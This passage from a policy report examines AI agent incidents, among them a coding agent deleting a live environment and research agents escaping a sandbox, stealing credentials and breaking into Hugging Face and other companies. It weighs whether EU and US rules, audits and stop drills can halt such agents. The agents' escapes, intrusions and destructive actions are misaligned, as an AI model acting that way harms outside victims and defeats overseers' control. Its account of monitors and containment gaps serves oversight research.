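Agents can also do damage in ordinary use, with access that their operators gave them. In December 2025, Amazon engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a live system. The Financial Times reported two months later that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, causing a 13-hour interruption to a service that customers use to track their cloud spending. Amazon blamed user error, saying that misconfigured access controls had given the engineer's role broader permissions than intended, and that any other tool or a manual change could have caused the same problem. It also said that the outage affected only that service, in one region.

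The two accounts are compatible. The permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose to carry it out, which are the two factors that Bouke's model multiplies. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the outage. But a person with the same permissions might well have hesitated before deleting a live environment, so the choice of tool still matters. An outage, unlike a secret intrusion, is obvious when it happens. Quick detection helped little here because the harm began with the deletion, and the 13 hours were spent on recovery. Amazon responded by requiring a second person's review for access to live systems, so that the check comes before the action.

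### Discovery times compared

The table answers the four questions for each case. "Unknown" means the accounts named above give no answer. The table shows a range where a date is given only to the month.

| Case | When the agent acted | Who noticed | Time to discovery | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | January 2026 | Anthropic, in a second search | 6 to 8 months | Token limit |
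| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | April 2026 or later | Anthropic, in its July review | Up to 16 weeks | Server stopped responding, in the run studied most closely |
| Claude Mythos 5, PyPI | April 2026 or later | PyPI noticed the package; Anthropic found the run in July | About 1 hour for the package; up to 16 weeks for the run | Session timed out |
| Anthropic's research model | Probably June 2026, a date that appears in its reasoning | Anthropic, in its July review | Probably 3 to 8 weeks | The model stopped |
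| Google Gemini, three companies | May 2026 | Unknown; Google heard in late July | 7 to 13 weeks until Google knew | The model stopped, according to Google |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unknown | Unknown; the institute reported it | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon Kiro | December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | The deletion was complete; recovery followed |

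Where the times are known, discovery came long after the harm. The Opus 4.7 run did its damage in an hour or two, and Anthropic took weeks or months to learn of it. Faster decisions would not have helped the victims, because detection alone took far longer than the attack. The delay also mattered after the runs ended, because agents had stolen credentials in several of these incidents, and victims who don't know about a theft have no reason to revoke the stolen credentials.

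Most of these discoveries came within about a week of one another in late July, regardless of when the breach had happened, because that is when people started looking. An intrusion from April therefore appears to have taken longer to find than one from June, although neither was harder to detect. Without the disclosure about Hugging Face, the delays between breach and discovery might all have been much longer.

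### Breaches that never become public

A breach that somebody stops after two minutes does little harm, and the company has little reason to publish anything about it. Even if monitors regularly stopped such runs, the public record would still consist mostly of the ones they missed. Anthropic's August account includes some cases of the kind that usually go unpublished. A review of the company's recent internal evaluations found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. The account doesn't include the dates of these cases or how any of them ended.

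Companies don't always disclose successful intrusions either. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google did not think the May hacks required public disclosure. It had known about them for about seven weeks when it confirmed them on 18 September, the day The Wall Street Journal reported them. On 16 September, OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents and a new process for reporting safety issues internally, as Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

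A second bias works in the other direction, because the published cases also exclude breaches that nobody has discovered yet, which would have the longest detection times. The published cases therefore can't show how often oversight succeeds, or even how long discovery typically takes. They do show that an agent can work for many hours, break into a stranger's systems and go unnoticed for months at a company that employs AI safety specialists.

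Estimating a success rate would require companies to publish the runs their monitors stopped and the total number of runs they monitored. Anthropic has said that it will regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. It is not yet clear whether those reports will include attempts that a monitor blocked.

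## What providers must do before an incident: safety frameworks, security measures and audits

When these breaches happened, the AI Act already imposed duties on the developers of the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2025, the duties have applied to every company that develops a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and places it on the market (a "provider"). The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules. The European Commission couldn't enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). That was 20 days after the last recovered action at Hugging Face.

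A duty that applies before an incident may require a document, a test or a working way to stop an agent. Documents and tests can make a stop more likely to succeed, but someone still needs a way to stop the agent.

### The four duties in Article 55

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the official text, sets out four duties in its first paragraph:

- The provider must evaluate the model, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". This calls for a test and a record of it.
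- It must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". This calls for action, but the provider chooses the measure. A way of halting agents would count, and so would many other things.
- It must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, "without undue delay". This calls for a document after the event.
- It must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This calls for working defences, but they protect the model from attackers and not other companies from the model.

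None of the four duties mentions stopping an agent. A lawyer could argue that the second duty implies it, because a provider whose agents can break into other companies can hardly mitigate that risk without being able to halt them. The argument seems sound, but it doesn't settle how quickly the provider must halt the agents or which runs it must be able to halt.

The rules may not have covered most of the agents in the July breach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, which could exclude the unreleased research model behind most of the attack. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* extends providers' duties to some internal uses, such as processes essential for providing a product to others. OpenAI could argue that running a prototype through a hacking test is the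 kind of research the definition excludes. It is clearer how the rules apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model involved, but that model played a smaller part in the attack.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code's safety chapter turns the four duties into ten commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. A provider that hasn't signed must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

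The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires every signatory to analyse four risks, including loss of control and cyber offence, even if its own search for risks doesn't turn them up. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It also defines tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin.

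Companies record much of this work in two documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company assesses and reduces risks and who is responsible. The Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time of release, justifies the decision to proceed and describes the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results themselves. A company generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

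The tests must be demanding. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and independent outside evaluators must normally take part. A company can go without them if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. Evaluators should, where appropriate, have access to the version of the model "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", because safeguards can hide what a model can do. This is a good reason to switch safeguards off, and OpenAI gives much the same reason for doing so in ExploitGym, but it means the Code encourages companies to run capable models without their usual restraints. The passage on access calls for companies to protect the model's security during such tests, but it doesn't require anyone to watch the test and be ready to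 end it.

The Code gives eight examples of safety mitigations and lets the company choose. They include filtering training data, "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs", and incident monitoring tools for agents. None of the eight is a means of halting an agent. However, an appendix requires companies to test a mitigation more thoroughly the more their case for accepting the risk depends on it. So a company whose Model Report relies on staff being able to stop a runaway agent has to test whether they can. This is probably the Code's strongest basis for requiring a test of live stopping, though it binds only companies that have chosen to rely on the stop.

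The security commitment mainly concerns theft of the model. At a minimum, a company must plan for insider threats and for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models, so the drafters considered that the attacker might be the company's own model. Two of the measures would help during a breach. One is sandboxing models, which the Code requires to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out. The other is intrusion detection on all networks and devices, with a security team that responds "in a timely and effective manner".

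In June, OpenAI had a monitoring tool and responders on call, and the responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. An inspector who checked only for a tool and a team would have been satisfied. The word "effective" could justify a harsher judgment, but mostly in hindsight, because the Code sets no time limit and doesn't specify when responders must halt a run.

Under the Code, monitoring after release is meant to check whether the risk assessment still holds, rather than to watch an agent at work. It lasts from the day a model goes on the market until the company retires it. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, offering rewards for finding flaws, and reading reasoning that the model doesn't show its users. The company must also give some outside evaluators free access to the released model, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than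 30 business days. This monitoring may reveal a dangerous tendency over weeks or months. If the company then finds the risk unacceptable, it may have to withdraw or recall the model, which takes the product off the market but isn't designed to stop a particular run in progress.

### The stop button in Article 14

The AI Act does explicitly require a means of stopping a different group of systems, those classed as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. Paragraph 4(e) requires that the overseers can "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

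Article 14 obliges the provider to build or specify the means of oversight. The European Commission's *Article 26* obliges the deployer, the organisation using the system, to appoint overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. If a system breaks the Act's rules, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text.

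These articles come much closer to requiring a live interruption than anything in Article 55. Overseers need authority as well as a stop button, because having to telephone a manager first adds to the decision time. But the articles leave the hardest engineering questions open. A machine saw is safe once its blade has stopped, but cutting off an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable, and a program the agent started earlier may keep running. Article 14 also sets no maximum time for the halt, and it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Technical standards could settle these points, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) reported that the standards for testing compliance were still in development.

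Whether an AI agent is high-risk depends mainly on its use, not on how dangerous it could be. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, and Annex I lists laws on products that may contain AI, such as machinery. An agent that sorts job applications is high-risk because Annex III covers employment. A coding agent usually isn't high-risk, even if it runs on a model that can break into servers. The agents in ExploitGym would almost certainly have fallen outside Article 14, and so would Amazon's Kiro when it deleted a live environment.

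The high-risk duties also don't apply yet. Those for Annex III systems, which are used in fields such as biometrics, education and migration, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* gives the same two dates for deployers.

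The Omnibus did not change the wording of the stop requirement. For regulated products, however, the Commission may now limit certain requirements, including those in Article 14, where other EU law already protects people at least as well (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products this affects.

| Rule | What it mainly requires | Does it require a means of stopping an agent? |
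|---|---|---|
| Article 55, evaluation | A test and a record | No |
| Article 55, mitigation | Measures that the provider chooses | Not expressly |
| Article 55, incidents | A report | No |
| Article 55, cybersecurity | Working protection of the model | No |
| Code, framework and Model Report | Documents | No |
| Code, safety mitigations | Chosen measures, and tests of those the company relies on | Only if the company relies on one |
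| Code, security | Sandboxes, intrusion detection and a response team | A timely response, with no time limit |
| Article 14(4)(e) | A working stop function | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 |
| Article 26(5) | Monitoring, and suspending use when there is a risk | The deployer must suspend use, on the same dates |

### What an audit can and cannot show

An auditor uses records, staff interviews and sometimes tests to compare a company's practice with a standard. An audit can establish that a monitoring tool runs on the company's servers, that named people are on call at weekends, and that a test last March ended with a successful halt. These facts are useful because a company without the tool or the on-call staff will probably fail during an incident.

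The same audit can't establish that a monitor will notice an attack through an unknown flaw, or that a tired engineer will identify and stop the right run at night. In July, OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in its package server, so the flaw couldn't have been on any checklist. An auditor could still have asked what would happen if the server failed to contain them, but answering that would have required trying to get past it.

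Scope is another problem, as the July breach shows. According to OpenAI, the agents ran without the safeguards that protect its products, including filters for dangerous cyber work, instructions to stay within bounds, and automatic review of risky actions. In what the company calls preliminary experiments after the breach, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure outside their task fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. OpenAI also applied the review model to transcripts from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

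If these results hold up, an auditor of OpenAI's products in June could have truthfully reported strong protections while agents using a more capable model ran without them in the research environment. To avoid missing such a gap, an auditor should first list every place where the company runs agents, then check which safeguards are on in each.

Model evaluations have a similar limitation. On 26 June 2026, the day agents took over OpenAI's package server, METR (2026) published an outside evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR a "railfree" version of the model and access to its raw reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. The evaluation was meant to measure how well the model performs software tasks, so even an accurate result couldn't have revealed what other agents were doing on OpenAI's network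 that evening.

Outside assessors can still identify a danger before it materialises. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working outside the company's control. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had "the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust, and it expected them to become substantially more robust within months. The July breach broadly fits that forecast. But METR had warned of a type of event, and OpenAI still had to detect the particular case.

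### The case for written frameworks

Paperwork is worth the effort alongside monitors and off switches, because several of the failures in June and July were of a kind that good paperwork prevents. The responders in June knew what the agents were doing but apparently had no rule requiring them to stop agents that used a shared server to get into the internal network. OpenAI is now writing such rules, with triggers graded by severity and a list of who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. These rules shorten the decision time because nobody has to work out the policy during a breach.

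Records also carry knowledge from one shift to the next. The people leading the July repair did not know about the message board, although the staff who handled the June alert did. To prevent this sort of loss, the Code says tracking has to start before an incident, because information about the incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of it.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in a software failure that it lacked adequate procedures to handle. On 1 August 2012 its faulty software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails pointing to an error before trading opened, and nobody acted on them. Knight also lacked adequate written guidance on responding to such an incident. Staff trying to fix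 the fault removed the new software from the servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse.

A written framework also helps outsiders, who can't hold a company to a standard it never wrote down. The Model Report's list of conditions under which a model would no longer be acceptably safe could be particularly helpful. If one condition were that agents had reached the internet from a closed test, anyone who saw this happen would know that the company's own safety case had failed. The Code would then require the company to update the report and repeat its full risk assessment, but it doesn't expressly require an immediate halt. A company could go further and commit to halting the tests at once if that condition were met.

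### Assessors inside the companies

After July, outside scrutiny moved closer to the companies' daily work, starting with an investigation after the event. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They published their account on 26 August and stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the text noted.

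The newer arrangements last longer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

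This is a considerable change from a year earlier, when OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as evaluations of the company's models that confirm or add to the evidence for safety claims. An assessor based in the company's offices can also learn which tests run without monitoring and whether the on-call staff have the authority they need.

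A third arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against.

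None of the published terms gives an assessor or auditor the power to order a stop. A bank examiner who finds a serious problem can't close the bank either, but works for an agency that can order the bank to change course. METR's staff can warn Anthropic and publish later, but they have no such agency behind them.

Giving outsiders the power to halt runs would have drawbacks. They may not know what else depends on a run, and an account that can halt every experiment in a company is an attractive target for intruders, including agents. Six people also can't follow tens of thousands of runs. Letting an embedded assessor raise a serious alert might achieve most of the benefit. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. The company's staff would therefore keep the power to halt runs, but they would have to either explain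 the activity or pause it.

### Drills as an audit of live stopping

An auditor who wants to know whether a company can stop an agent could simply make it try. Suppose the auditor writes a small program that behaves like an agent going out of bounds. At a random hour, in a randomly chosen part of the company's systems, the program tries to log in to a decoy server that no run has any reason to use. A senior manager knows about the drill, but the responders don't. The auditor then notes four times:

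1. The program's first forbidden action.
2. The moment an alert reaches somebody who can respond.
3. The order to stop.
4. The last action by the program or by anything it started.

The intervals between them are the detection time, decision time and stopping time. The auditor should compare their sum with the time to harm. A second planted program should hold a copy of the first one's credentials, so the auditor can see whether the stop reaches it too. If nobody notices, the drill counts as a failure, because leaving it out of the average would remove the worst results.

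Drilling at random hours matters because a company that drills only on weekday afternoons learns little about how it would respond at night or on a weekend. A 40-hour working week covers only 24% of all hours, so about three in four random drills would fall outside it. The first leak from Hugging Face came early on a Saturday, and the alert that led OpenAI to end the tests came on a Sunday.

Good drill results also mean little without the share of workloads covered. Suppose monitors that can trigger a halt cover 80% of a company's agent runs, and staff stop 90% of drills in those runs within an hour. The company could advertise a 90% success rate. But if nobody would notice a drill in the other 20%, the rate across all runs is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. An auditor who samples only from workloads the company has put forward will never find this gap, which in July was in the research environment.

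The number of drills limits what anyone can conclude about the failure rate. If a company passes all n of its drills, and the drills are independent and representative, the highest failure rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Passing four quarterly drills is compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. Passing thirty drills lowers that limit to about 10%, and passing weekly drills for a year lowers it to just under 6%. An annual exercise is good training for staff but provides almost no information about the failure rate.

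A company could pass every drill by halting runs whenever anything looks suspicious. The auditor should therefore also include harmless events that resemble dangerous ones, such as a permitted scan during a hacking test, and count how often staff halt those runs. This would also test the judgement that responders got wrong on 27 June, when they had to tell a dangerous scan from an expected one. Some false halts are worth accepting, though how many depends on how much is lost when a run is interrupted.

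Other industries already use parts of this method. The EU's algorithmic trading rules (Delegated Regulation 2017/589) require investment firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately and to have monitoring systems that generate alerts within five seconds of the event. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years, normally without their defenders' knowledge. American nuclear regulators have long required plant operators to be able to recognise and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the first clear indications. They also track how often operators make these decisions correctly and on time, and a rate below 90% has traditionally led to extra scrutiny.

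The comparison has limits. A trading firm knows where its orders are, whereas agents may have hidden credentials or left programs on other companies' machines. Nuclear operators usually know the date of a major exercise. Even so, these rules show that a regulator can set a legal time limit in seconds or minutes and check that it is met. Neither Article 14 nor the Code sets such a limit.

Drills can't remove the main uncertainty, because an auditor can plant only signals that somebody has thought of. Having skilled attackers choose a new route each time would reduce this problem but not solve it. Frequent drills could also teach responders to assume the next alert is an exercise, so staff should have to complete the halt even when they suspect a drill. OpenAI plans automated probes to test regularly whether its security controls work as intended. Such a probe can show that an alert fires,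 but a drill would also have to include the person on duty.

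## What happens after an incident: reports, information requests and orders

A company that learns of a breach by its agents may have to report it to regulators, who can then ask questions, order changes and impose fines. The reporting deadlines start when somebody learns of the incident, so the time taken to detect it doesn't count toward them.

### Reporting deadlines and what starts them

The Code of Practice sets a different limit for each kind of harm. Under Measure 9.3 of its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a company must send the AI Office a first report within:

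- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company can leave the root cause for later updates, which are due at least every four weeks, or for a final report, which is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. The measure doesn't require the company to stop its agents before reporting.

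OpenAI connected its agents to the breach of Hugging Face on 20 July, so its five days to report ran until 25 July, 12 days after the last recovered action. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), the company reported the incident to the AI Office. Anthropic found three of its four incidents in July. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic came across the transcripts only in August, so the reporting period for that incident could not have started earlier. The period will therefore rarely start for a company that never reviews its transcripts.

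California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text published by the legal database Counsel Stack, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. Developers can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate the safety frameworks that the law requires (CalMatters, 2025).

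New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the normal limit to 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, will introduce the same limit at about the same time.

The July breach might not have triggered the American deadlines, because these laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists four kinds under New York's law. Theft of a model and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. The third kind is a catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, outside an evaluation, to get around controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The July breach injured nobody and took place during an evaluation.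 Fischer and Presta say that California and Illinois use essentially the same definition and that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

Lawyers also dispute whether the EU's reporting duty applied. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, disrupted infrastructure or serious damage to property. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach of Hugging Face arguably had none of these consequences. The Commission's guidelines and the Code do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding and the Code is voluntary. Bastians and Herbosch argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

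Companies don't always report incidents when regulators think they should. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report about its RubyGems incident in May.

The organisation that agents break into may also have a duty to report the incident. NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity, covers organisations in fields such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. Article 23 requires them to send an early warning to a national authority or incident response team within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Whether this duty applied to Hugging Face depends on how national law classifies a platform that hosts models and data.

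The table compares these limits with the July breach, which lasted 57 hours and 36 minutes from the first leak to the last recovered action. The last column is based on the generous assumptions that the responsible company recognised the attack at the first leak and that the rule applied.

| Rule | Who reports | First report due | Deadline compared with the end of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, early warning | Breached organisation | 24 hours | 33 h 36 min before |
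| Code, critical infrastructure | Developer | 2 days | 9 h 36 min before |
| NIS2, fuller notification | Breached organisation | 72 hours | 14 h 24 min after |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developer | 72 hours | 14 h 24 min after |
| Code, cybersecurity breach | Developer | 5 days | 62 h 24 min after |
| SB 53 | Developer | 15 days | More than 12 days after |

Even on these assumptions, the 24-hour deadline would have expired about six hours after the agents gained administrator rights over several of Hugging Face's clusters.

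A report can still help end activity that continues elsewhere. The agents inside OpenAI kept working until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut them out. Under NIS2, a national response team should answer an early warning within 24 hours where possible, and can give advice if the organisation asks. The team could also pass technical details of an attack to AI companies so that they can check their own agents. This might not have been enough in July, because Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July and OpenAI still took four days to make the connection.

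Victims need the information most urgently, since they have to revoke stolen credentials, but the Code's reports and California's routine ones go to regulators. According to Fischer and Presta, after OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

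### What the AI Office can demand

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026 as three increasingly severe steps, backed by fines.

The European Commission's first step is to request information. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it can ask a developer for its safety documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission sets a deadline in each request, and the Act gives no minimum or maximum.

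The second step is to evaluate the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can do this if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

The third step is to request measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a provider to do three things "where necessary and appropriate":

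- (a) take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- (b) reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level
- (c) restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

Point (a) covers only Articles 53 and 54, which deal with technical documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. It omits Article 55, which contains the duties to mitigate systemic risk and report serious incidents, so the Commission can't use point (a) to demand that a developer comply with those duties. The Commission can ask for mitigation under point (b), but only after an evaluation. Point (c) has no such condition, so on its wording the Commission could ask for a recall sooner than for a milder measure. In practice, the requirement that a measure be necessary and appropriate would probably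 prevent this unless the danger were severe.

Refusing a request under Article 93 can lead to a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose them for an intentional or negligent infringement of the Act, which would include infringing Article 55, or for a failure to supply information, give access to a model or carry out a requested measure. The official text sets the same limit for every ground, although Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% for failures to supply information or access. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings to the company and hear the company's response.

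### Whether these powers can reach a running agent

No official can halt an agent directly under these articles. The AI Office has no connection to a developer's computers, so it would have to tell the company to act. It would also have to learn of the breach, most likely from the company's own report.

The procedure is also slow. Article 94 of the Act gives developers the hearing rights in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which normally allow a company at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts against it. An authority can skip this step in urgent cases, so it could make a same-day request, but it would still need an evaluation before requesting mitigation. The AI Act also gives the Commission no explicit power to order emergency interim measures for general-purpose models, like the one it has for online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act.

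The AI Office also prefers to start with discussion. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. The office could hardly monitor agents live with so few staff. As of July 2026 it had 145 employees, 38 of them in its AI safety team, according to a Commission official cited in Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

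These powers are more useful between incidents, because an order that comes too late to stop one breach could still prevent the next. After an evaluation, for example, the Commission could ask a company to keep certain tests offline until it has fixed the sandbox. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify which measures they can require, and suggested restricting internet access as one possibility.

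Point (c) is little use against a model that never reached the market. OpenAI can't recall the research model behind most of the July attack because the company never sold it. The Commission could threaten to restrict OpenAI's commercial models instead, but it would have to justify restricting them because of a different model's behaviour. Pandit also warned that a provider can respond to a restriction by saying it has shut down the model and now uses a different one.

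### The dispute over testing before release

The AI Act may not apply to these tests. Article 2(8), in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions."

The Commission argues for a broad scope. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that, in Commission officials' view, the exclusion no longer covers a test once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites people familiar with the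 matter who argue that the incidents could also amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Critics reply that the Act regulates products. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the law relies on concepts such as "placing on the market", and that experts have no clear consensus on models still in testing.

The exception for real-world testing doesn't clearly apply to OpenAI's test, because OpenAI meant the agents that escaped to stay in a sandbox. Article 3 of the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the rules. This describes a planned trial, and the detailed rules for real-world tests of high-risk systems in Springlex's *Article 60* also suggest one. The exception is easier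 to apply to a test with deliberate internet access, such as the UK AI Security Institute's.

The critics seem to have the better argument on the wording alone for a model that was still unreleased, because Article 2(8) excludes an activity and doesn't mention its consequences. But under their reading, a developer would have the fewest duties while testing its most capable models with safeguards off, which is when the July breach happened. A court might avoid this awkward result by reading Article 55 as a duty to assess risks before release, and treating the escape as evidence that the company assessed them badly.

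The exclusion covers activity before a model reaches the market, so its protection varies by model. It should offer OpenAI little help with GPT-5.6 Sol if the company was already selling that model in the EU when the tests ran. Article 2(6) separately excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. According to Recital 25 (artificialintelligenceact.eu), other AI systems remain subject to the Act even when used for research.

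California addresses internal use more directly. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, large developers must, about every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries give the state some information about unreleased models, but they are too infrequent to reveal a breach in progress.

### Enforcement since August 2026

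The Commission has taken two sets of formal steps, and a third may follow. News reports sometimes describe all of this as one investigation.

*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the European Commission sent general information requests to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September 2026. This was the first use of the new powers, 50 days after the last recovered action at Hugging Face. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

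Separate requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concern the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported them on 14 October. According to Constantin's summary of it, the AI Office sent these requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. In a speech in Dublin the same day, Virkkunen mentioned information requests but didn't name the companies, and the topics she listed were those of the general requests. The clearest confirmation came in December, when a Commission spokesperson said that officials were assessing replies from both companies. Stanciuc adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

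On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal cases against both companies and could open proceedings that month or in January. The spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". As of 6 December, almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face ended, the Commission had announced no formal case, order or fine over the incidents.

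### What the outside investigation examined

OpenAI also accepted an investigation that no law required. The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, using records of agents that had posted on the message board. OpenAI could redact their report.

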